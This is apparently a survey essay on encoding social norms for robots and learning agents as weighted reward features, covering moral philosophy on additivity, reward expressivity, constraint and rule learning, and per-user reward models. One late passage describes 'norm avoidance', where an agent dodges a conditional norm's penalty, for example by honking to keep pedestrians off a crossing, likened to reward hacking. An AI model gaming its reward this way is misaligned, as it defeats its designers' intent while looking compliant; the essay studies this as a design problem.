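The researchers' summary also claims that the method needed ten times fewer preference questions to reach the same accuracy. This can only refer to the second stage, because all the methods received the same number of questions in the first. That number was 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. If one method needs 10 questions in the second stage and another needs 100, their totals are 110 and 200 when the first stage takes 100. The tenfold reduction matters most if a robot learns the effects of context once and then serves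 many people or tasks.

The comparison also favoured calibrated features in two ways. First, when only one feature was affected, the researchers assumed that the teacher knew which one, so all 100 questions could be about that feature. The network that learned 50 people's rewards had only two questions per person. Second, the simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes.

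The learned features did not fully capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random questions that miss important parts of the state space. Their simulated heat could take any value between 0 and 1, so a stove that was completely off would almost never have come up, and even at heat just above 0, the true feature falls steeply near the stove. The learned feature for distance from the laptop also went wrong when the cup was full, staying low almost everywhere. The researchers suggest choosing questions more actively, or collecting more data within a single important context. In a real kitchen, the stove is off most of the time, so examples of a cold stove would be easier to find.

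They also asked 12 people to teach features for distance from a person and distance from a stove by answering 100 questions for each. The participants then inspected four unlabelled versions, trained on 0, 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, and rated how well each captured what they wanted. They rated all the trained versions above the original feature. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers, then levelled off. The contexts in this study took a few fixed values, and the problem with the cold stove did not appear.

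People can evidently answer these questions, which was not obvious beforehand. But the participants judged pictures of the features, and the study did not test whether a robot using those features would behave as they wanted. About half the participants described a similar pattern for each feature, and the rest wanted their own variations.

### Do reasons add up?

Moral philosophers disagree about a similar question: whether a consideration counts for the same amount wherever it occurs.

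W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that we have several basic duties, among them keeping promises, repairing harm we have caused and helping others. Each of these *prima facie* duties always counts, but another can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should stop to help at an accident on the way, but because the promise still counts, they owe the friend an explanation. Ross gave no formula for the weights and thought that people have to judge the balance in each case.

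Weighing duties leads easily to adding up reasons. *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* explains part of the appeal of an additive model, which makes sense of the feeling that considerations pull in different directions when we deliberate. The model also supports a common way of arguing in ethics, comparing two cases that differ in a single factor. In James Rachels's 1975 example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under water, and lets him die. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

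According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan (1988) objects in *The additive fallacy* that the inference depends on a hidden assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Without that assumption, a factor could make no difference in the bath case and a large difference elsewhere. One could also find another pair of cases that differ only in that one act is a killing, and in which the killing seems far worse. If Rachels's inference from the first pair is valid, so is the opposite inference from the second, and killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die. Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way.

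Kagan can accept all of this and still weigh factors against each other. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) describes someone who must steal a boat to save a drowning person, and says that the answer depends on which factor outweighs the other. He treats how the factors interact as a further question. In the stove example, if closeness counts in proportion to heat, the two are multiplied, so closeness contributes nothing when the stove is cold. A learner that inferred the weight of closeness from two routes past a hot stove and then used it beside a cold one would be making Rachels's inference.

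Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), where he defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason at all to give it back. Guo and colleagues' waiter faces a full reversal, because being next to a guest is good if the guest wants a drink and bad if not. Their activation scores can't be negative, so no score can reverse a norm, and the method can represent the reversal only by shifting influence from one reward to another. A calibrated feature can reverse by itself, because its network can rank distances in opposite orders in different contexts.

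### Three replies and their price

Defenders of constant weights can reply that the examples describe the reason too loosely. The reason is that I borrowed the book from its rightful owner, which always counts in favour of returning it. In the kitchen, the reason is the risk of heat damage. A robot with a thermometer on its gripper could put a fixed weight on the temperature there and wouldn't need to calibrate its distance from the stove. Designers would do well to use such a measurement when it exists, but there is no sensor that detects whether a guest wants company.

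Dancy resists the reply by distinguishing a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. On his view, the borrowing is the reason, and your rightful ownership enables it to count. He also allows for conditions that strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves, and the heat of the stove could be described as one of these. It isn't clear that any behaviour could settle this part of the dispute, because a single feature "close to a hot stove" can give the same scores as a feature "close to a stove" whose weight increases with heat. It matters more to a learner whether the list of such conditions ever ends. If it doesn't, a robot that has learned how heat affects the stove norm may still be unprepared for wet varnish on the cupboard next to the stove.

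Warren Quinn's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is that comparing pairs of cases like the one in the bath measures the wrong thing. He thinks that killing is harder to *justify* than letting die, and that this can be true even if an unjustified killing is no worse than an unjustified letting die. In his analogy, the police may enter a home on grounds that would not be enough for an ordinary citizen, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. A factor can therefore affect what we may do in a constant way even if its effect on how much we blame people varies. Teachers' ratings have the same problem if they mix how bad an act was with how strong a reason would have been needed to permit it.

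Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, questions how much additivity rules out in the first place. His example is a view he attributes to Kant, that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose the four combinations have these values:

| | Unhappy | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| Vicious | 0 | −2 |
| Virtuous | 1 | 3 |

Weights on "happy" and "virtuous" alone can't produce this table, because happiness would then add the same amount in both rows. If we add a third feature, "happy and virtuous", with weights of −2 on "happy", 1 on "virtuous" and 4 on the combination, the sums match all four values.

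Brown makes a related point about propositions. The value of "X and Y" can't always be the value of X plus the value of Y. "X and X" is just X, so any X would have to be worth twice itself, which is possible only if its value is zero. The rule fails because it counts overlapping parts twice. When the parts don't overlap, additivity barely restricts the values of the complete combinations and is compatible with the view about happiness and virtue.

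Adding an *interaction feature* such as "happy and virtuous" therefore keeps the weighted sum workable, but most of what Kagan and Dancy say about the original features remains true, because happiness no longer has one weight that applies everywhere. With enough interaction features, a weighted sum can reproduce any table of values. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,023 possible combinations of one or more. A learner that gave each combination its own weight could fit any norm, but it would have no basis for predicting a combination it had never seen. The claim that norms are weighted features is informative only if a few interactions are enough, which depends on the norms.

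Brown also says that additivity makes a substantive claim when the parts could exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. A robot can't be close to a stove without the stove having some temperature, so how a designer divides the value of that moment between features is partly a matter of convention. But the first half of a walk could have been a whole walk, so the norm reward makes a substantive claim when it assumes that each half contributes the same amount whatever happens in the other.

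## Can weights express prohibitions, sequences and conflicts between norms?

Adding up weighted features assumes that enough of something good can make up for anything bad, and that the order of events doesn't matter. This works fairly well for keeping to the right in a corridor, but less well for a prohibition like "don't push anyone down the stairs" or a sequence like "pay before leaving".

People who write norms as explicit rules usually sort them into three *deontic* categories: *obligations* (what an agent must do), *prohibitions* (what it must not do) and *permissions* (what it may do). The first two are interchangeable, since a prohibition on leaving without paying is also an obligation not to leave without paying. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, keep both because they find it more natural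 to use prohibitions for what should never happen and obligations for what someone must do by a deadline.

A negative weight can represent a prohibition, and a penalty for each step on which a duty remains undone can represent an obligation. Permission is harder to represent, because a weight of 0 could mean either that people allow something or that nobody has ever thought about it. Permission to leave the road to get around a pothole cancels the prohibition on leaving it, which a lack of information doesn't do.

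### A weight sets a price

In the hall, the robot loses 1 point for every step and 2 more for each step on the left. A route with four steps on the left therefore loses 8 extra points, and the robot takes it if it saves more than eight steps. With a weight of −1,000, the route would have to save more than 4,000 steps, but the robot would still take it if it did.

A weighted norm can be broken when other considerations outweigh it, and for many norms that is about right. Someone late for a train cuts across the corner, and most people would break a speed limit on the way to a hospital. For other norms, such a trade seems wrong however large the gain, and the natural response is to make the weight so large that nothing outweighs it.

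Whether this works depends on the choices the robot faces. Suppose no shortcut in the building saves more than 50 steps. A weight of −51 then keeps the robot off the left side whenever another route exists. But suppose the floor is wet, and taking a route one step shorter carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robot slides to the left for one step. The expected penalty is only 0.051 points, so the robot takes the shorter route. A larger penalty would prevent this, but with any finite penalty the robot will still accept a small enough risk to save a step.

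*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. If one reward has strict priority and a second only breaks ties, no single reward function can rank all policies the same way, except in degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards always rank policies identically. The paper also proves that if a single reward can reproduce some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too, so a more complex formula wouldn't help.

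Ranking every policy correctly is a strong requirement. Skalse and Abate note that if the designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward will achieve this. They consider the whole ranking more informative because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones. But a robot that can plan exactly in a small hall may do well enough with a large weight.

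Strict priority may not be what people want either. If every trip carries a tiny risk of touching someone, a robot that gives "never touch anyone" strict priority over its errands will never run them. A common compromise is a *budget*, under which the agent maximizes its task reward while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit.

A single weight can't express a budget, such as a rule that allows up to four steps on the left per trip. Under this rule, the robot may take four steps on the left to shorten the trip by one step, which requires a penalty below 0.25 per step on the left. It may not take five even to shorten the trip by 100 steps, which requires a penalty above 20. A feature that is 1 for the fifth and every later step on the left would work, but to compute it the robot has to remember how many such steps it has already taken.

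### Norms about order

The norm "pay before leaving" also requires memory. A shopper who pays and then leaves has the same feature counts as one who leaves and then comes back to pay, so without discounting, any weights on "paying" and "leaving" give both shoppers the same total reward. If the state contains only the shopper's position and what they are carrying, standing at the exit with an apple is the same state whether or not they have paid for it.

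The usual remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. The robot keeps a yes-or-no record, "carrying unpaid goods", which becomes true when it takes something off a shelf and false when it pays. Leaving while the record is true is then an ordinary feature, and a negative weight on it works in any shop where the robot can recognize shelves, tills and exits. This makes the planning problem larger, because each such record can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024.

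A *reward machine* organizes this memory as a small set of stages, with a separate reward function for each stage and rules for moving between them. Reward machines can handle norms that an agent can check with a fixed amount of memory. For example, "Pay before leaving" needs only one yes-or-no record of whether the agent has paid. If the number of trolleys were unlimited, "Bring back as many trolleys as you took" would need a counter with no upper limit, which a reward machine can't provide.

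In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study what a reward can express when it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They consider three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies or as a ranking of routes. For each, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no suitable reward. In one example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to that direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no such reward makes these four better than all the others.

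A room with two doors, A and B, shows why. Suppose the norm is to go in through one door and out through the other, so that people don't block each other. A robot enters, delivers a parcel at a desk and leaves, and at the desk its state no longer shows which door it used. Four plans are possible, and each plan's score is the score for its way in plus the score for its way out:

| | Out by A | Out by B |
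|---|---|---|
| **In by A** | breaks the norm | follows the norm |
| **In by B** | follows the norm | breaks the norm |

Together, the two plans that follow the norm use each way in once and each way out once, and so do the two plans that break it. Both pairs therefore have the same combined score, so the plans that follow the norm cannot both score higher than both plans that break it. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

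A robot could still comply with the norm if it were rewarded for entering by door A and leaving by door B, since this would make one of the acceptable plans the best. But it would have stored something narrower than the norm. If door A were locked, the robot would have no reason to leave by a different door than the one it entered by. If the state includes the door it entered by, a single weight on "leaving by the same door" is enough to express the norm.

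Abel and colleagues tested how often the problem occurs by generating random sets of acceptable policies for very small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Random sets differ from norms in many ways, so these results don't show how many real norms are affected. But a designer can check a particular case with Abel and colleagues' efficient algorithm, which either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

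They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The budget of four steps on the left is an example. A penalty of 0.2 per step gives the right choice in a hall where the shortcut has four steps on the left and saves one. A penalty of 21 gives the right choice in a hall where the shortcut has five steps on the left and saves 100. Neither penalty works in both halls.

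### The case against learning norms as rewards

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, think that reward is the wrong form for norms. An agent that learns only from reward never forms a principle such as "don't steal", so it can't reason with the principle, weigh it against another or cite it to justify its actions. They add that the agent can't represent a conflict between norms, because it only chooses between actions. The agent also breaks norms while it is learning, since it has to find out what is wrong by doing it.

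These objections are strongest against a reward function that gives each state an unexplained number. A robot with named features can report that it walked on the left because the route on the right passed three people. It can also recognize a conflict between norms when every available route is penalized for violating at least one. But its justifications would be incomplete because, as Malle and colleagues pointed out, a weight alone doesn't distinguish a norm from a preference.

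Their alternative starts from demonstrations by agents that never break a norm, and it makes very cautious inferences:

1. When the learner sees an agent take an action in some state, it records the action as obligatory in that state for that task.
2. If it later sees an agent take a different action in the same state, it reclassifies both actions as permitted.
3. It treats every action it has never seen as forbidden, unless someone tells it otherwise.

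The learner then practises the task, choosing only among the permitted actions, so it has nothing to learn where an action is obligatory.

Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket with 437 squares, where the first task was to fetch a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had to make a decision. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of practice, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. On a full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations per attempt early in training.

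The comparison of speeds favors the cautious learner, because the ordinary learner had no demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a program trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the basket, −1 for each step and −50 for each norm violation. The norms that the cautious learner picked up so quickly were therefore first specified as a weight on a feature, the −50 for each violation.

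Scheutz and Little also ran maximum-entropy IRL on the basket task. It took about 50 hours and recovered the reward for the basket and the cost of each step, but nothing they could use as a norm. The implementation may have contributed to the running time, since Ziebart and colleagues had fitted their model to taxi trips across Pittsburgh. The missing norms are less surprising, because the state contained only the learner's position. A shopper on the way to the basket also gains nothing by walking into a shelf, so the demonstrations gave little evidence about how bad that would be.

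The larger problem is that most of the 278 actions the algorithm counts as obligatory are probably just the quickest way to the basket. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one and a "forbidden" one merely inefficient. They also acknowledge that obligations tied to particular squares don't carry over to a supermarket with another layout. The stored policy failed in the L-shaped hall for the same reason. If an accident puts the robot on a square that appears in no demonstration, the robot has no permitted action.

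A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It finds the places that all demonstrations pass through in the same order, and checks which facts about the agent changed between each place and the next. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, have something in it, pay and be at the exit. These obligations apply in any supermarket, and Scheutz and Little show how to write them so that they keep their order. But only paying is clearly a norm. A shopper who can't find anything to buy doesn't have to buy something, so the algorithm doesn't separate norms from the task, as the formula R_task + R_norm at least does.

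### Weights on explicit norms

Scheutz had already combined explicit norms with weights in earlier work with Daniel Kasenberg, which Scheutz and Little summarize. Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Always: not outside with unpaid goods" is a norm of this kind. Each norm Nᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and when the agent can't obey all its norms, it minimizes the total weight of those it violates, for as short a time as possible. Roughly,

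cost of a route = w₁ · (violations of N₁) + w₂ · (violations of N₂) + …

This is again a weighted sum of features, where the features are norm violations. The norms can refer to the past and the future, and the agent can cite them. The weights resolve conflicts between norms.

Suppose a fire alarm goes off in the shop. Leaving with unpaid goods carries a penalty of 10, and each step of delay in leaving carries a penalty of 4. If the till is five steps out of the way, going there to pay adds a penalty of 20, so the agent walks out without paying. If the till is only one step away from its route, the added penalty is 4, so the agent pays.

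Kasenberg and Scheutz also inferred the weights of given norms from behaviour. An observer who sees a careful shopper make both of these choices can conclude that, for the shopper, leaving without paying is worse than one step of delay but not as bad as five. In further work, they looked for a small set of norms that, with the best weights, fits the observed behaviour as closely as possible. According to Scheutz and Little, these methods had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains, and they did not represent obligations and prohibitions explicitly.

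### Learning what people never do

If a norm really is a strict prohibition, a learner can look for it directly. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the task reward and wants to find out which states, actions or features are off limits. Adding a constraint C removes every route that violates it from the maximum-entropy model:

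P(r) = exp(R(r)) / Z(C) if r respects C, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(C) sums exp(R) over the routes that remain. The best constraint makes Z(C) as small as possible without removing anything that someone has been seen to do. It therefore prohibits behavior that R predicts but that no one has been seen to do.

In the first hall, a learner that knows only the penalty for each step gives route B a probability of 0.88. Then it sees someone take route A. The constraint "no steps on the left" removes B, so the probability of A rises from 0.12 to 1. The learner rejects the constraint "no steps near a person" because it would remove A, the route the person took. The gradient step from the same observation gave passing people a positive weight. Constraint inference avoids that mistake, but it doesn't estimate how much people mind passing someone.

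The method depends on perfect compliance. If 27 people out of 100 take route B, as the true weights predict, the learner can't infer any constraint on the left side. Scobee and Sastry state this limitation and hope to reduce it.

They also have to restrict which constraints the learner may consider. If the learner could forbid any combination of states and actions, the best explanation would always be that everything nobody has done is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry treat this as a trivial answer to avoid, whereas Scheutz and Little deliberately have their learner adopt it for safety. Scobee and Sastry's program adds one simple constraint at a time and stops when another would hardly improve its predictions.

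On a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the program identified several of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for the opposite corner of the bottom row would not have made that move even if it were allowed. The researchers then ran the program on the recorded paths of 16 volunteers who had walked around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free squares as forbidden. These constraints applied to individual squares, and Scobee and Sastry did not test them in another room. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to systems where actions have uncertain results and also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

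Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, allow violations and learn what each one costs. They too start with a known task reward. Maximum-entropy IRL finds the weights that explain how people actually behave, and the difference between the two lists is the penalty:

ω_penalty = ω_task − ω_learned

Apart from the sign, this is the same as the norm reward. To allow comparison with strict prohibitions, the researchers also converted penalties into probabilities that something is forbidden. When they counted anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as forbidden, their method did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's on the same grid.

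Glazier and colleagues also tried to carry penalties over to new grids. After a program had learned from 50 demonstrations on one grid, they moved the start, goal, coloured squares and forbidden squares, and gave it 50 demonstrations on the new grid. Over 50 repetitions, a program that started with the old penalties improved faster and ended with a higher reward than one that started without them.

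This shows that old weights give a learner a head start when it also has new demonstrations, but not that it can apply a norm where nobody has demonstrated it. The choice of features probably limited what could carry over. Of the 92 features, 81 stood for individual squares, eight for actions and three for colours. A penalty on a colour or an action still means the same thing on a new grid, but a penalty on a particular square is wrong once the forbidden squares have moved.

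### Learning rules

Like a good feature, a logical rule can cover situations the learner has never seen. *Rule induction* searches for rules that fit a set of positive examples without fitting the negative ones. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) used it to teach a robot about property. After someone stopped it from throwing away certain objects, the robot could form the rule "forbid trash if owned by anyone". It could also accept a rule directly and narrow it if earlier examples contradicted it.

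The robot is often unsure who owns what. If it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to someone, it refuses to throw the wallet away as long as the user has set the threshold below 75 per cent. A robot that used a weight instead would multiply the penalty for throwing the wallet away by 0.75 and compare the result with the benefit of a tidy table. The weight has the advantage of letting the robot be more careful with a wallet than with a soda can at the same level of doubt.

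Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn rules from the behaviour of a whole group. Their simulated world has apple trees, a river that gets dirty and plots of land that belong to particular agents. A prohibition might forbid taking apples from someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, a cleaner agent has 20 steps to clean it. Each agent assumes that the others mostly follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, so it treats another agent's passing up an obvious benefit as possible evidence of a norm.

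Suppose an agent thinks it 5 per cent likely that taking apples from other people's land is forbidden. It then sees three others leave such apples alone. If each had a 95 per cent chance of doing so under the norm and a 10 per cent chance without it, the probability of the norm rises to 98 per cent.

The agents subtract the expected cost of violations from their ordinary reward:

R′ = R − Σ (probability of the norm) × (cost of violating it) × (1 if the agent violates it, 0 otherwise)

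Here too, explicit rules become weighted features. The agents learn which rules are in force, while the designer sets the penalty for breaking them. Oldenburg and Tan report that their agents learned norms from far less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. Norms also persisted as newcomers replaced experienced agents, and groups that began with different beliefs could settle on a common set of norms.

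To keep planning manageable, the agents ignore an obligation until something triggers it. A cleaner may therefore be 25 steps from the river when its 20-step deadline starts. An agent that planned ahead with a penalty for missed deadlines would have stayed closer.

*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines rules with penalties in simulated traffic. The program looks for something that its own best policy would do but the experts never did, treats it as an example of a violation and generalizes it into a readable rule such as "don't drive off the road". It then adds a penalty for breaking the rule and repeats the process. When the researchers put a pothole in the road, a car with strict rules got stuck in front of it, while a car with penalties left the road to pass the pothole and carried on.

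This example has no quantitative results, and its outcome depended on the size of each penalty. The program gives newer rules larger penalties, although the order in which someone learns two norms is a poor guide to which one matters more. The rule about the pothole therefore outweighed the older rule about the road. If the program had learned the two rules in the opposite order, the car might have driven into the pothole.

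The methods differ in how much they learn and how much a person has to supply.

| Method | Supplied by people | Learned | Treatment of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheutz and Little | Facts that describe each state | Obligatory and permitted actions, general obligations | Ruled out |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Norms, in part of the work | Weights, and in part of the work the norms | Cost |
| Scobee and Sastry | Task reward, possible constraints | Which constraints apply | Ruled out |
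| Glazier and colleagues | Task reward, features | Size of each penalty | Cost |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Vocabulary for rules, cost of a violation | Which rules apply | Cost |
| Deane and Ray | Vocabulary for rules | Rules | Cost, higher for newer rules |

Rules still need good features. "Don't drive off the road" carries over to another town only if the car can recognize a road there, and in these methods a person chose "on the road" as a feature in advance.

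### Ranking norms that conflict

When norms conflict, people often know which one takes priority but can't say by how much. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) summarizes a method by Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan that starts from such a ranking. A *restraining bolt* adds to an agent's reward whenever the agent satisfies a rule written in temporal logic.

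The original version rewarded mere compliance, which led to the problem Malle and colleagues warned about. A rule such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" counts as satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians, so an agent can collect rewards by dawdling on an empty street. The three researchers found cases where every choice of reward made the agent either dawdle or ignore the norm, so they switched to penalizing violations.

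Penalties also suit *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply once someone has broken another norm. Suppose drivers must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. A strict constraint on the distance gives no guidance after the driver has violated it, but a separate penalty for failing to slow down still gives the driver a reason to do so.

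In the newest version, each norm is a separate objective, and an algorithm calculates how large the penalties must be to enforce the ranking. Suppose, for example, that no route on a map gains more than 20 points by breaking norms, and that no route enters a dangerous area more than ten times. A penalty of 21 points per entry then keeps the agent out unless a higher-ranked norm requires it to go in. For a deadline to take priority over any number of entries, the penalty for missing it must exceed 10 × 21 + 20 = 230 points.

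In one test, an agent had to reach a market by a deadline and keep out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked first. It entered a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start. Later it could have collected more resources by entering another, but it took the permitted path.

According to AIhub, an agent that learns optimal behaviour is guaranteed to violate norms as little as possible, with priority to the highest-ranked ones. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the penalties only have to make the right policy best, not rank all the others. It also suggests that an agent moving to a new place should keep the ranking of norms and calculate new penalties. On a larger map where breaking a norm could gain 500 points, for example, a penalty of 21 would be far too small, but the ranking would still be correct.

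An agent can also avoid the penalty for breaking a conditional norm by preventing the condition from arising. For example, an agent that loses points for not stopping when pedestrians are at the crossing could sound its horn to keep them away. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designer didn't intend. Writing the norm in logic doesn't prevent this, because the agent never violates the rule as written. A penalty for scaring people away would, but the designer would have to anticipate the behaviour.

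## Can the same features serve people with different norms?

In the building where people keep left, the robot can compute every feature it used before. Only the weights have changed, from (−2, −5, −1) to (2, −5, −3). If people and communities usually differ only in their weights, a robot that moves between them can keep φ and learn a new θ for each one.

Learning a new person's weights takes little data because k known features leave only k numbers to learn. Suppose a resident would walk some whole number of extra steps, from 0 to 15, to avoid passing one person. The robot can ask whether the resident would walk at least eight, then keep halving the range until it finds the number after four answers. Ten norms would take about forty answers. Real people are less consistent, so a robot would need more answers, but the total would still depend on the number of features and not on the size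 of the building.

The answers must also separate the features, which one walk in the first hall did not do. When teaching data leave some features underspecified, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that the robot first use its knowledge of these gaps to correct its estimated weights, then direct the person's attention to the neglected features when it asks for comparisons.

### Storing feature counts

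New weights give the robot a new reward, but it still has to find a good policy for that reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) proposed a shortcut in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. For each policy π it has learned, the agent stores the expected feature counts that follow each possible action:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φₜ | action a in state s, then policy π ]

These *successor features* are Abbeel and Ng's feature counts, computed separately for every starting state and first action. Multiplying them by any list of weights gives the value of taking action a and then following π:

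Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·θ

When the weights change, the agent can re-score all its old policies with one multiplication each.

Suppose the robot has stored route A, the best under its original weights, and route B, the best for an urgent errand. Under the keep-left weights, A scores −35 and B scores −16, so B is better. But a third route with nine steps, all on the left, would score −9. The robot never stored it because it was a poor choice under both earlier lists of weights.

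The method can do better than choosing one old policy and sticking to it. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy, so it can switch between policies on the way. Barreto and colleagues prove that the result is at least as good as the best stored policy if the stored counts are exact. In the example, the robot therefore loses at most 7 points. They also bound the loss relative to the best possible policy:

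loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · distance to the nearest known weights + ε)

Here φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list at any step, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The nearest known weights are those for the urgent errand, (−2, −5, −3), at a distance of 4. With γ = 0.95 and no errors, the bound is about 277 points. It correctly implies that old policies work well for similar people, but it is far too loose for a robot to use to judge whether people are similar enough.

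The stored counts also apply to only one building. Barreto and colleagues assume that the transition law stays the same, but it changed for the robot in the L-shaped hall, which kept its weights and had to compute new counts. A robot that meets new people in a new building therefore has to learn both new weights and new counts. Barreto and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), extends the guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

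In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms and collected three kinds of objects, and the reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. The changes in weights in these experiments represented new goals in a familiar place. A change in a community's norms has the same mathematical form.

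### Weights for each user of a language model

Companies that train language models usually combine many people's ratings into a single reward. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) object that if 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other, always giving the first leaves 49 per cent dissatisfied. Choosing at random in the same proportions satisfies only about half on average. A model that knows which user is asking could satisfy nearly everyone.

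One method learns features φ(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y from many raters' comparisons, with a separate set of weights for each rater. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for comparisons, this is logistic regression, so the fit cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

Their analysis of the training data favours many raters over many answers from each. With m raters who each give n answers, the main part of the bound on the error is proportional to

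√((variation within a person / n + variation between people) / m)

Suppose both kinds of variation equal 1 and there is money for 1,000 answers. Then 100 raters giving ten answers each produce an error term about 2.3 times as large as 1,000 raters giving one each. However, one answer reveals very little about a rater's own weights. In the grid-world test of shared features described earlier, spreading the answers over 50 people produced worse features than spreading them over 10.

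Barreto and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on about 61,000 pairs of responses. A program computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property. The method did not see these properties and had to learn its own features. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70 per cent of their preferences correctly. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 users, and there were 8,192 possible users, so this result is respectable. About 30 comparisons were enough for good performance.

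The most informative comparison was with a model that learned its features without distinguishing between raters. Fitting new weights to those features worked no better than using a model that didn't adapt at all. Features learned from average opinion may leave out the properties that people disagree about. The large language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, but both are now old.

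The simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of shared features, as the method assumes. For a more realistic test, the researchers used eight or ten existing reward models as users, each trained on human preferences. With 50 comparisons from a model it had not seen in training, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model represents the average of many people, and the researchers kept only examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work for real individuals.

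### Combining several people's norms

A robot may also have to combine what several people have shown it. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) designed *MORAL* for this purpose. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward fᵢ for each demonstrator, then treats these rewards as features:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

The designer can add a task reward to the list. The program keeps a probability distribution over the nonnegative weights w. It plans with the average weights, has someone choose the better of two resulting routes, and updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem. It selects pairs for which either choice would rule out many of the remaining weights.

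In one simulation, an agent in a burning building had to rescue six people and spend time at a fire extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, an agent trained with MORAL rescued 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with a method that learned one reward from comparisons alone rescued 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps there, even after 1,000 comparisons. MORAL had the advantage of demonstrations and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher.

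A second simulation had conflicting norms. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned floors, and both avoided breaking vases. A program could steer the agent to many balances between deliveries, helping and cleaning by changing how it answered comparisons. When Peschl and colleagues left out the delivery reward and the program always preferred the route with more broken vases, the agent still learned to break fewer, because both learned rewards penalized broken vases and no mixture with non-negative weights could reverse that.

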